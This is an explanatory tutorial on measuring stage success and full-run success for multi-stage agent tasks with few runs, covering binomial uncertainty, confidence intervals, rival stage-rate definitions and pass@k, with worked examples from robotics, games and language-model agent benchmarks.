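# Reporting stage success and full-run success for long agent tasks with few runs

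## Stages, full runs and the statistics they need

Many tasks used to evaluate robots, game-playing programs and language-model agents have several parts in a fixed order. The agent, the program that chooses the actions, has to complete all of them in one attempt. Evaluators publish some numbers for the parts and others for the whole task, and the two can differ so much that they seem to come from different agents.

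Take a kitchen robot that must fetch a bottle from a shelf, open it, pour a glass and return the bottle. Each of these is a *stage*, an ordered part of the task with its own pass condition (for opening, say, that the cap is off and the bottle still upright). The complete ordered sequence is the *route*, and one attempt at the whole route from its starting point is a *full run*. Write K for the number of stages and n for the number of full runs. Here K = 4, and suppose that n = 10 and that a run ends at the first stage the robot fails, whether it drops the bottle or runs out of time. The ten runs might go like this:

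| | Fetch | Open | Pour | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that began the stage | 10 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Runs that passed it | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Three of the ten runs got to the end, so the *full-run success rate*, the share of full runs that meet the success condition for the whole route, is 30%.

### Where the agent fails and how often it finishes

An engineer trying to improve this robot will look at the pouring column, because four of the seven failed runs ended there. Someone deciding whether to buy the robot cares more about the 30% success rate on full runs. Neither can work out the other's number from their own. For example, a robot whose seven failures were spread evenly over the stages would also finish three runs in ten, but would need quite different repairs.

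Stage success and full-run success can differ widely on the same task. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) compared three learned controllers, or policies, on a two-armed robot that had to pick up two spatulas, flip a pancake and put it on a plate. One policy picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 of its runs, but lifted the pancake in only 5 and finished the task in 4. The full-run rate of 17% makes the policy look worthless, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues object that it does more than half the task every time. The objection is fair, but the full-run rate still matters to a user who needs the whole task done.

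The gap can be wider in games. In *How Far Can We Go with Pixels Alone?*, Xu, Bugti and Verbrugge (2026) tested agents that navigate commercial action games from the screen image alone, with the enemies switched off. Each route had six stages, and each agent made ten full runs of it. On one route in *Dark Souls III*, the simplest agent passed 83.3% of stages on average but completed only 2 of its 10 runs. It completed so few because it passed the third stage only 20% of the time, although it passed another stage 80% of the time and the other four every time. The test protocol also helped keep the average high. When the agent ran out of time on a stage, the software loaded a saved game further along the route (a *checkpoint reset*), so the agent could still pass later stages after failing the third.

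A change in where runs fail sometimes explains a change in the full-run rate. *I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot that has to leave one building, cross outdoor ground, enter a second building and find an object there, with no resets between the four stages. Adding completion checks and limited recovery to a fixed chain of navigation programs raised full success from 2 of 174 missions (1.15%) to 7 (4.02%). The number of missions that reached the final object search rose from 10 to 33, while the success rate among those missions barely changed (20.00% to 21.21%).

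### The same measures under different names

Authors in different fields measure much the same things but share few terms for them. A full run may be called a rollout, a trial, an episode, a mission or an attempt, and the names for stages and success rates vary as much. Two further examples come from robotics and cybersecurity. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's TRI LBM Team (2025) scored robots on jobs such as coring an apple and installing a bicycle brake rotor. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports how a language-model agent performed on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and an average of 22 steps per attempt.

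| Field | Work | Stage | Full-run success | Partial progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Xu and colleagues | milestone, segment | route success rate (RS) | milestone success (MS) |
| Robotics | TRI LBM Team | milestone | success rate (SR) | task completion (TC) |
| Robotics | Kress-Gazit and colleagues | sub-goal | overall success | yes/no counts per sub-goal |
| Navigation | Shu and colleagues | stage | full success rate (FSR) | completion success rate (CSR), stage-conditional success |
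| Language agents | AI Security Institute | step | attempts that solve the whole range | average steps completed |

Some of these names are easy to misread. SR means success on the whole task in the Toyota study, but Shu and colleagues use it for success on a single stage tested alone. "Completion" suggests a finished run, but TC and CSR both give credit for unfinished ones. TC counts every milestone the robot reached, while CSR counts only the unbroken sequence of passes from the start.

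Another name, *average chain length*, comes from CALVIN, a robotics benchmark of five instructions in a row. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that it is the sum of the shares of sequences that complete at least one instruction, at least two, and so on up to five. For the kitchen robot, this sum is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.4 stages, the average number it passes before it fails or finishes.

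### Why full runs are few

Ten full runs is common in this literature, and twenty or fifty is generous, partly because runs take time and money. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the institute's hardest simulated network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. An evaluator can afford many runs at that price, but has to pay for them again for every model and setting.

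The institute's earlier 32-step test shows the trade-off between run length and number of runs. It set budgets in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Three of the older models got 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 each up to 100 million.

Games cost less money but still take a lot of time. The durations that Xu and colleagues report imply that their simplest agent takes about 23 minutes for an average run on the *Elden Ring* route. With three agents and six routes, even ten full runs per agent on each route add up to 180 runs and roughly 45 hours of play, not counting reloads.

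Trials on physical robots usually need a person to reset the scene and score the run. In the TRI LBM Team's experiments, an operator matched the objects on the table to an overlaid photograph before each run, then answered a sheet of yes/no questions while the robot worked. The team ran 50 trials per task, policy and condition on hardware, compared with a planned 200 in simulation, where a reset takes almost no effort. Automation can sometimes replace most of the operator's work. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, a system with learned resets and automatic scoring, in which one robot station made about 850 attempts at drawer tasks in a day with three human interventions. Drawer tasks are short, however, and a station could not run an hour-long task nearly as many times in a day.

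Longer runs do not make up for having few of them. As Gao and colleagues put it, a 1,000-step episode still counts as one trial. An agent may work for five hours and log thousands of actions, but the run adds only one success or one failure to the full-run success rate.

### A success rate as an estimate

The usual model supposes that each full run under the stated conditions succeeds with a fixed probability p, which we can't observe directly. If s of the n runs succeed, the observed share $\hat p = s/n$ is an estimate of p. For example, if the robot succeeds in three of ten runs, we estimate its chance of finishing at 30%, but the true chance may be different, and another ten runs would probably give a different estimate.

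How different depends on the *binomial model*. It assumes that every run has the same p and that the result of one run has no bearing on the result of another. The probability of exactly s successes is then

$$\Pr(s) = \binom{n}{s} p^s (1-p)^{n-s}.$$

The factor $p^s(1-p)^{n-s}$ is the chance of one particular order of successes and failures, and the binomial coefficient counts the possible orders. For a robot whose true rate is 30%, ten runs give:

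| Successes in ten runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2.8% | 12.1% | 23.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

Three successes is the most likely count, but it occurs only slightly more than a quarter of the time. With the same robot, about 15% of such experiments would show one success or none, and another 15% would show five or more.

The *standard error* condenses this table into one number, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. Score each run 1 for success and 0 for failure. A single score has variance p(1−p). Variances of independent scores add, so the total over n runs has variance np(1−p), and dividing the total by n divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives

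$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.021} \approx 0.145$, or about 14.5 percentage points. It falls to 6.5 points with 50 runs and 4.6 with 100. Because of the square root, halving it takes four times as many runs. In practice p is unknown, so evaluators use $\hat p$ instead.

The figure after a ± sign is sometimes a standard deviation rather than a standard error. Xu and colleagues give the simplest agent's average stage success on the *Dark Souls III* route as 83.3 ± 29.3%. The 29.3 is the standard deviation across the six stages. It reflects how much the stages differed in difficulty (five were easy and one was hard), so it would stay large even after a thousand runs.

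### What a confidence interval means

A *confidence interval* is a range that a fixed procedure computes from the results. The procedure returns a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and for a 95% interval it has to satisfy

$$\Pr(l \le p \le u) \ge 0.95$$

whatever the true p may be. The probability here belongs to the procedure. The true rate stays put while l and u change from one experiment to the next, and in at least 95% of repeated experiments the range covers p. Any single range either covers it or does not. Coverage alone is also cheap: *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that the interval from 0 to 1 always satisfies the condition and provides little insight. A useful interval has to be short as well.

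The simplest confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which has only approximately 95% coverage. For three successes in ten, it runs from 2% to 58%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a robotics paper with ten trials per task, uses a better approximation, the Wilson interval, and gets 11% to 60% for the same result. The upper limits are close but the lower limits differ, because the simple method treats the skewed binomial distribution as a symmetric bell curve. The simple method fails completely when all runs fail or all succeed. With no successes in ten, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that success is impossible. Such results are not rare, since nine of the 18 combinations of agent and route in the game study had no completed run.

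In robotics, *Memory Without Curation* (2026) and the Toyota study instead plot a probability distribution over p. Both start by treating every value of p as equally plausible, then update on the results. For three successes in ten, the resulting distribution has a mean of one third. Unlike a confidence interval, it shows how plausible each value of p is given the data, but it requires choosing a starting assumption.

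### Independence between runs and between stages

This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and alike. A simulator can come close to guaranteeing this. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for estimating how often a trained controller fails, resets the simulator to a fresh random state before each episode so that nothing carries over. Independent, similar runs are harder to achieve in a laboratory. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a robot fold shirts from five fixed starting arrangements, both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from another. One policy's overall rate of 72% therefore combined very different success rates, and would have changed with a different mix of arrangements. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the same policy went from 13 successes in 20 runs to none in 8 on the same four arrangements.

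Ten runs that share conditions can give much less information than ten independent runs. Suppose the kitchen robot makes five runs in the morning and five in the afternoon, and the light in the room determines whether it can see the bottle. In the extreme case, all five runs in a session succeed or fail together. The evaluator then has only two independent observations. With a true success rate of 30%, the standard error is 32 percentage points, while the formula with n = 10 gives 14.

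The same problem arises between stages within a run. Stages are independent if passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next, but in physical tasks there is often a clear reason to expect that it does. For example, a robot that grips the bottle by the neck passes the fetching stage but makes the cap harder to reach. Shu and colleagues make the same point about navigation, where a robot may validly complete one stage but face the wrong way for the next. Ten runs of four stages can therefore yield up to forty stage results, but these may not be forty independent trials.

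They also often yield fewer than forty, because a run that ends early leaves the later stages untried. The kitchen robot returned the bottle in 3 of the 4 runs that got that far, and the standard error on that 75% is about 22 points, larger than the one on the full-run rate. Much bigger experiments can also have few attempts at later stages. With the fixed chain of programs, only ten of the 174 navigation missions reached the object search, so the 20.00% success rate for that stage is based on two successes in ten attempts.

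## Three ways to compute a stage success rate

To compute a success rate for a late stage, an evaluator has to choose which runs to count in the denominator. Different choices can give rates for the same stage that differ by more than a factor of three.

Suppose a game-playing agent must cross four rooms in order, and a run ends at the first room it fails to cross. In ten runs, the agent crosses the first room 8 times, the second 4 times, the third 3 times and the fourth 2 times.

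| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that entered | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | |
| Runs that crossed | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | |
| Conditional rate | 80% | 50% | 75% | 67% | 68% |
| Cumulative rate | 80% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 42.5% |

The *conditional stage rate* divides the runs that passed a stage by the runs that reached it unaided. The *cumulative stage rate* divides the runs that passed this stage and every earlier one by all runs. Write $N_k$ for the number of runs that passed stages 1 to k without a reset, with $N_0 = n$. Then

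$$\text{conditional rate} = \frac{N_k}{N_{k-1}}, \qquad \text{cumulative rate} = \frac{N_k}{n}.$$

For the fourth room, these are 2/3 and 2/10. An agent that crosses the fourth room has crossed all four, so the last cumulative rate, 20%, is also the full-run success rate.

The *all-runs stage rate* is the share of all runs that pass a stage when every run attempts it. The evaluator can't compute it from these ten runs, because two never entered the second room. That would need checkpoint resets, which move an agent that fails one room to the entrance of the next. If $M_k$ of the $n$ runs then pass stage k, whether or not they passed the earlier stages, the rate is $M_k/n$.

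Suppose resets don't change the unaided results. One of the two runs that failed the first room now crosses the second, so 5 of 10 runs cross it. Six runs have had a reset before the third room, and five of them cross it. Seven have had one before the fourth, and six of them cross it. The all-runs rates are then 80%, 50%, 80% and 80%, with a mean of 72.5%. A paper could report 68%, 42.5% or 72.5% as this agent's "average stage success", and the full-run rate would be 20% in every case.

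### Conditional rates describe the runs that got there

The conditional rate is the natural one for finding a weak stage. *DuoBench* (Jülg, Bien and colleagues, 2026) uses it for eleven tasks for two-armed robots and calls the stage with the lowest conditional rate the *bottleneck stage*. In the example, the bottleneck stage is the second room, at 50%. The lowest cumulative rate would not identify it, because cumulative rates never rise along the route, so the last room always has the lowest rate or ties for it, whichever room is hard.

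Two controllers in *DuoBench* show why this is useful. On a three-stage task with a cube and a hinged chest, ACT, which learns a single task from demonstrations, and π0.5, a general-purpose model, each succeeded in 26.7% of 300 simulated runs. ACT's bottleneck stage had a conditional rate of 39%, while π0.5 had a different bottleneck, with a rate of 56%. ACT also completed more of the stages on average, 55% against 39% for π0.5. An engineer would work on different problems in the two controllers, although their full-run rates are identical.

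At late stages, these rates are based on few runs. One more success in the fourth room would raise its rate from 67% to 100%, and one fewer would lower it to 33%.

The runs that reach a late stage are also a selected group. They may have started from an easier position or left the agent in an unusually good or bad position for what follows. When Shu and colleagues tested the last stage of their navigation missions separately, their agent found the object in 40.5% of 200 searches. In full missions, it found the object in 7 of the 33 cases (21.2%) where it reached that stage. Selection is one possible reason for the gap, but the two sets of searches also began from different positions and with different histories. Shu and colleagues warn against treating the two rates as interchangeable.

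Selection can also distort a comparison between agents. The navigation system with completion checks and recovery reached the object search in more missions than the fixed chain (33 against 10), but its conditional success rate there was almost the same. If the additional missions, which the fixed chain had failed at an earlier stage, were harder, the system with checks and recovery could be better at object search without having a higher rate.

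If no run reaches a stage, its conditional rate is 0/0, which Shu and colleagues treat as undefined, not as zero. Averaging the remaining stages can then be very misleading. Suppose an agent passes the first two of four stages in all ten runs but never passes the third. Its conditional rates are 100%, 100% and 0% for the first three stages and undefined for the fourth. The three defined rates average 67%, even though the agent never finished a run.

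### Success after a chosen checkpoint

An evaluator interested in one ability may want to compute the success rate only over runs that reach a single chosen point in the task. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents on security tasks. In its main task, the agent has to find a piece of information, carry out some intermediate steps and then use the information. The task is meant to test the last part, and a run that never finds the information provides no evidence about whether the agent can reuse it.

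For each task they therefore choose a *gating checkpoint*, the earliest point at which the agent has what it needs to use the ability in question. Reaching this point is called *exposure*. They report the full-run success rate, the share of runs that reach exposure, and the success rate among those runs. In the earlier example, with the second room as the gate, these are 20%, 40% and 50%. The 50% covers all stages after the gate, so it is lower than the third room's conditional rate of 75%, because a run must also cross the fourth room to count as a success.

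In a first set of 15 runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the task 5 times, a full-run success rate of 33%. It found the information in only 6 runs and succeeded in 5 of those. Nine of its ten failures therefore happened before it could reuse the information, so the full-run rate mostly reflects how often it found the information. Six runs is a small sample for judging reuse, but a larger follow-up had a similar result, with success in 205 of the 210 runs where the information was found.

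The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash had the opposite problem, succeeding in only 90 of 249 exposed runs (36.1%). These totals pool runs in which the agent received a hint, an uninformative message or no message. With the uninformative message, it found the information in 90 of 91 runs, so at most one of its failures there came before exposure.

Shao and colleagues keep the unexposed runs in the full-run rate. Dropping them would raise Gemini 2.5 Flash from 33% to 83% in the first experiment, even though it would still fail the whole task two times in three. Counting the exposed runs can also show that an experiment did not test its question. Another of their tasks was supposed to compare how agents behave after a second ambiguous result, but none of the 20 runs reached one.

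### Cumulative rates and completed prefixes

Cumulative rates keep every run in the denominator, so it doesn't shrink at later stages and the rates aren't limited to runs that passed the earlier ones. Papers use different names for them. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), on household robots, uses "reach rate", and *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses "stage-wise success rate", which a reader could easily mistake for a conditional rate.

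The drawback of cumulative rates is that an early failure lowers the rate of every later stage. Suppose an engineer fixes the problem in the second room, so that all eight runs that enter it cross it, while the conditional rates for the last two rooms stay the same. The cumulative rate doubles from 30% to 60% for the third room and from 20% to 40% for the fourth, even though the agent is no better at either room.

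The differences between successive counts are often more informative. In the original ten runs, two ended in the first room, four in the second, and one each in the third and fourth. *RoboCasa-Shift* reports this kind of count as the *first incomplete subgoal*, but warns that it doesn't show when things began to go wrong. For example, a robot might grip an object badly in one stage and drop it in the next.

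The completion success rate (CSR) of Shu and colleagues, which credits only a mission's *completed prefix* (its unbroken passes from the start), is the average of the cumulative rates:

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{N_1 + N_2 + \dots + N_K}{nK}.$$

A mission that completes two of four stages contributes 0.5. For the rooms, the CSR is (8 + 4 + 3 + 2)/40, or 42.5%. The percentages that Shu and colleagues publish for their full missions imply these counts:

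| | Missions | Left first building | Crossed outdoor ground | Entered second building | Found object | CSR | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain | 174 | 52 | 35 | 10 | 2 | 14.22% | 1.15% |
| With checks and recovery | 174 | 79 | 63 | 33 | 7 | 26.15% | 4.02% |

The second system passed 83 more stages, but only five of these were object searches. CSR weights leaving the first building and finding the object equally, so it can rise a lot while the number of finished missions hardly changes. Shu and colleagues recommend publishing all the counts from $N_0$ to $N_K$. Readers can use these to calculate the conditional rates, the cumulative rates and the CSR.

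They also measure progress by distance. *Route completion* is the distance along the planned route to the point nearest where the robot stopped, divided by the route's full length. On the full missions, it was 35.62% for the fixed chain and 47.79% for the other system, both well above the CSR. A robot can get credit for distance without passing the stage, for example by stopping just outside the right door. In a shorter test of crossing outdoor ground and entering a building, route completion was about 83% and 82% for the two systems, but full success was 12.5% and 32.5%.

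Two further metrics describe how the robot travelled. *Distance compliance* is the share of outdoor travel in areas open to pedestrians, averaged over all missions with any outdoor travel, including failed ones. It was 43.81% for the fixed chain and 56.05% for the other system. *Success weighted by path length* (SPL) gives a failed mission 0 and a successful mission the length of the reference path divided by the distance travelled, capped at 1. The fixed chain scored 0.90% and the other system 1.08%. Dividing SPL by the full success rate gives the average for successful missions alone, about 78% for the fixed chain and 27% for the other system. The other system finished more missions but appears to have made long detours, although this comparison rests on only two successes for the fixed chain and seven for the other system.

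Cumulative rates become harder to interpret when routes have different lengths. *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* includes tests that split 20 trials evenly between two goals with different numbers of stages. At each stage, it divides the number of successes by the number of trials whose goal has that stage, so the rate can rise from one stage to the next. For example, if all ten trials with a two-stage goal fail immediately and all ten with a three-stage goal succeed, the rates for the three stages are 50%, 50% and 100%.

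They also assume that an agent can't skip a stage. *Reveree* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work out how compiled software functions, gives an example of a run that reached the first two and the last two of eight stages and solved the challenge. The run's completed prefix is two stages long, but an evaluator who counted every stage up to the furthest one reached would credit it with all eight. *Reveree* therefore also reports the share of runs that reached each stage, regardless of the other stages.

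### All-runs rates depend on the starting state

With resets, every run attempts every stage, so a hard early stage no longer leaves later stages almost untested. But a stage's success rate then depends on the state from which the agent continues.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from software engineering. In ChainSWE, agents fix a series of bugs in the same codebase. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier changes. Of the 663 failures on later bugs in one setting, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from the correct version. In SWE-Milestone, scores were about 80% or higher when agents started each milestone from a prepared copy of the code, but the best score was 38.03% when they worked through the milestones continuously.

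Besides changing the files or the agent's position, a reset may clear a long conversation history, add instructions for the next step, or give the agent a new budget. Peng and colleagues treat these as separate interventions and want evaluators to state which ones a test includes. The same stage can have a different success rate under each.

Some benchmarks avoid mixing the two kinds of start by running separate tests. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, tests individual stages separately from ten long tasks with no resets between stages. Success was low on most of the long tasks, and good results on individual stages did not reliably carry over to them.

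### The game-navigation study

Xu and colleagues ran three agents ten times each on six routes. They used checkpoint resets within these 180 full runs, which gave 1,080 stage attempts. The *Naive* agent steers straight towards whatever its vision model identifies as the way forward. *FSM* adds a finite-state machine, a set of rules for switching between actions such as scanning the surroundings, advancing and getting unstuck. *Full* adds a memory of views that led to bad decisions.

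Before the tests, a person played each route and stored images of a target view for every stage, such as a door at the end of a hallway. An agent passes a stage when its screen matches one of the images for that stage closely enough. If there is no match within a fixed time, the software records a failure and carries out the reset.

After a failure, the agent presumably restarts at the milestone it just failed to reach, which is where the paper's definition puts the start of the next stage. The paper is ambiguous about this because it describes the software as loading the save for the *next* milestone. Taken literally, this would put the agent at the following stage's goal, so it would pass that stage without moving or skip it. The results don't fit that reading, since all ten of the Naive agent's runs on the *Elden Ring* route failed the second stage and needed a saved game for the third,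 which only two passed.

The table gives full-run success followed by the mean all-runs stage rate.

| Route | Naive | FSM | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Archives (*Dark Souls III*) | 20% / 83.3% | 50% / 88.3% | 20% / 78.3% |
| Irithyll (*Dark Souls III*) | 20% / 73.3% | 30% / 71.7% | 20% / 75.0% |
| Undead Parish (*Dark Souls*) | 0% / 40.0% | 0% / 55.0% | 10% / 58.3% |
| Painted World (*Dark Souls*) | 0% / 38.3% | 0% / 48.3% | 0% / 46.7% |
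| Chapter 3 (*Black Myth: Wukong*) | 0% / 61.7% | 40% / 83.3% | 20% / 75.0% |
| Raya Lucaria Academy (*Elden Ring*) | 0% / 27.0% | 0% / 38.3% | 0% / 52.0% |

On Irithyll, FSM has the highest full-run rate and the lowest mean stage rate, although it finished only one more run than the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. The number of runs, out of ten, that passed each stage shows where they failed:

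| Route | Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Archives | Naive | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| | FSM | 10 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| | Full | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Irithyll | Naive | 10 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| | FSM | 10 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| | Full | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| *Black Myth* | Naive | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
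| | FSM | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| | Full | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

For Grand Archives, these figures are enough to work out the other two stage rates as well. Every run passed stages 1, 2, 5 and 6, so a run succeeded exactly when it passed both stage 3 and stage 4. The Naive agent passed stage 3 in two runs and completed two runs, so both runs that passed stage 3 must also have passed stage 4. The same reasoning for the other agents gives these means over the six stages:

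| Agent | All-runs | Conditional | Cumulative | Full-run success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 83.3% | 86.7% | 46.7% | 20% |
| FSM | 88.3% | 90.6% | 68.3% | 50% |
| Full | 78.3% | 81.7% | 51.7% | 20% |

Naive has higher all-runs and conditional means than Full but a lower cumulative mean, and each finished two runs. Full passed stage 3 more often, which raises its cumulative rate. It was weak at stage 4, passing in two of the five runs that got there unaided and in none of the five that started from a saved game. Its all-runs rate for that stage is therefore 20% and its conditional rate 40%. The saved game might have been an awkward starting point, or those five runs might have been going badly for some other reason, but five runs of each kind are too few to tell.

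The reconstruction also gives an uncertainty for the mean stage rate, which the ± figures in the paper do not. The 29.3 in the Naive agent's 83.3 ± 29.3% on Grand Archives is the standard deviation of its six stage rates (100, 100, 20, 80, 100 and 100). The uncertainty from having only ten runs depends instead on how much the number of stages passed varies between runs. Two runs passed all six stages, six passed five, and two passed four, so the standard error of the mean is 0.2 stages, or about 3.3 percentage points, roughly a ninth of 29.3.

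Two agents can have the same mean stage rate but different full-run rates. FSM on the *Black Myth* route and Naive on Grand Archives both averaged 83.3%, but FSM finished four runs and Naive finished two. Each agent failed ten of its 60 stage attempts. Naive's failures were spread over eight runs, while FSM's were in only six because four of its runs failed both stage 2 and stage 5. The mean stage rate misses this difference because it doesn't depend on which failures happened in the same run.

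Naive's results on *Black Myth* differ even more by method. It never passed stage 2, so its cumulative rate is 100% for stage 1 and 0% for the other five, and it has no conditional rates after stage 2. Its mean cumulative rate is 16.7%, while its mean all-runs rate is 61.7%. On Irithyll, failures are spread over too many stages to work out how many runs were still unaided at each one, so a reader would need the run-by-run results to calculate the cumulative and conditional rates.

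## Full-run success, partial credit and which runs count

Evaluators define a successful full run in different ways and don't always include the same runs in the denominator. Either choice can change the full-run success rate by a large factor.

### When a run counts as a success

An evaluator can require every stage in order or check only the final outcome. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that answers business questions from a company's database. For each finance question, an expert wrote down the expected answer and the tables and steps that should lead to it. In 30 runs on these questions, the stronger of two model configurations always gave a complete and plausible answer, but 15 of the runs didn't use the prescribed table and 27 skipped a required breakdown of the figures. An evaluator who accepts any plausible final answer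 would count 30 successes, while one who requires the breakdown would count at most three.

The stricter rule makes sense here, because an executive who asks why revenue changed needs the breakdown. It would make less sense for the *Reveree* run that skipped four of eight stages and still solved its challenge. Some benchmarks use both rules. In *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026), an agent directs up to three simulated robots. The software checks the state of the simulated world for each stage that involves an action, and checks the order of the actions only where the task requires it.

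Resets matter even more. In the game study, the Naive agent passed the last stage of the Grand Archives route in all ten runs, but in eight of them it needed a saved game to continue after failing the third stage. Its full-run success rate is 20% if a reset disqualifies a run and 100% if only passing the last stage counts.

Retries within a run are less clear-cut, because recovering from a mistake is part of many jobs. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 business tasks in areas such as finance, logistics and manufacturing, and tested five language models on them. Agents could correct their mistakes, but corrections used up a limited allowance of tool calls, equal to the number of calls in a scripted solution plus half the number of those calls that carried out business operations. Among runs that hit an error within the length of the scripted solution, the success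 rate on the smallest tasks rose from 13.6% at that length to 70.8% at the end of the full allowance. On the largest tasks, it rose from 5.3% to 27.4%. Some of the gain came from having more time to finish, but a test that stopped at the scripted length would have counted many eventual successes as failures.

An evaluator also has to decide when to check. *SkillHorizon* checks the final state, so an agent gets no credit for work that a later change invalidated unless it redid that work. A stage rate normally counts a pass when it happens. If the kitchen robot opens the bottle and later knocks it over, the robot has passed the opening stage but may fail a check of the final state.

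Finally, something other than the agent should check the work, because an agent can submit a final answer long before it has finished. On the largest *SkillHorizon* tasks, 54.0% of the failed final answers came from runs that had met less than a quarter of their goals and still had more than half of their tool calls left. Programs can check most business records and simulated objects, but free text is harder. *MAGMA-Bench* has a fixed language model judge open-ended answers against a rule written for that episode, but a simple acknowledgement only has to be non-empty, so a single run can include both strong and weak checks.

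For the kitchen robot, full success might require that the glass holds at least 200 ml and the closed bottle is back on the shelf within ten minutes, with no human help and at most two attempts at each grip. A scale and a camera would confirm the result.

### Success in at least one attempt or in every attempt

Some evaluators give an agent several attempts at each task and combine the results. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

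$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

With k = 1, both equal p, the ordinary success rate. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work from investment banking, consulting and law, ranks agents by pass@1. For larger k the two measures move apart quickly:

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k, p = 30% | 30% | 65.7% | 83.2% | 97.2% |
| pass^k, p = 30% | 30% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0006% |
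| pass@k, p = 90% | 90% | 99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| pass^k, p = 90% | 90% | 72.9% | 59.0% | 34.9% |

An agent that finishes three runs in ten will almost certainly finish at least one of the next ten, but not all of them. pass@k is the relevant number when failed attempts do little harm and someone can recognise a success, as when a programmer runs the tests on five candidate programs and keeps one that works. It would be misleading for the kitchen robot, whose owner has to clean up after every failed attempt. The owner cares more about pass^k, since a robot that pours correctly nine times in ten has only about a one in three chance of getting through ten evenings without an accident.

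In practice p is unknown. Suppose s of n runs succeeded. The usual estimates imagine drawing k of those n runs at random:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With three successes in ten runs and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three runs. Of these, 35 contain no successes and one contains three, so the estimates are 70.8% for pass@3 and 0.8% for pass^3. They differ from the table's 65.7% and 2.7% because substituting the observed 30% for p in the formulas underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k on average. When k equals n, the estimates can only be 0% or 100%, so an evaluator needs more runs than the reported k.

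An evaluator can't calculate pass@k or pass^k from a benchmark's average success rate alone. Suppose an agent always succeeds at one task and never at another. Its average is 50%, and so are its pass@3 and pass^3. A second agent that succeeds half the time at each task also averages 50%, but its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%. The evaluator has to compute each measure for each task, then average across tasks.

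An agent that succeeds on every repeat may still do different things each time. Kolli and colleagues asked each of 50 questions three times. On 41 of them, the stronger configuration changed the tables it used or its interpretation of the question between repeats. If the checker tests only whether an answer is plausible, all three repeats can pass even when their answers contradict each other.

### The case for strict success and the case for partial credit

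Users and risk assessors both have good reason to want the full-run success rate as the headline number. A user who needs a finished job gets little from 90% of one. A risk assessor needs to know whether an agent can carry out the whole dangerous task, since the parts may be harmless separately.

Strict success can't separate agents that almost never finish. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of professional computer work, with tasks taken from projects that experts had already completed. On the 38 tasks in the hardest of its three tiers, the average full-pass rate was below 1%. The table gives the share of tasks with full credit and the mean score for some of the tested combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools.

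| Harness and model | Easiest tier | Hardest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% / 64.7% | 0.0% / 11.2% |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% / 67.4% | 2.6% / 12.8% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 34.3% / 63.4% | 0.0% / 5.2% |
| Grok CLI, Grok 4.3 | 9.0% / 30.4% | 0.0% / 2.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 13.4% / 22.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

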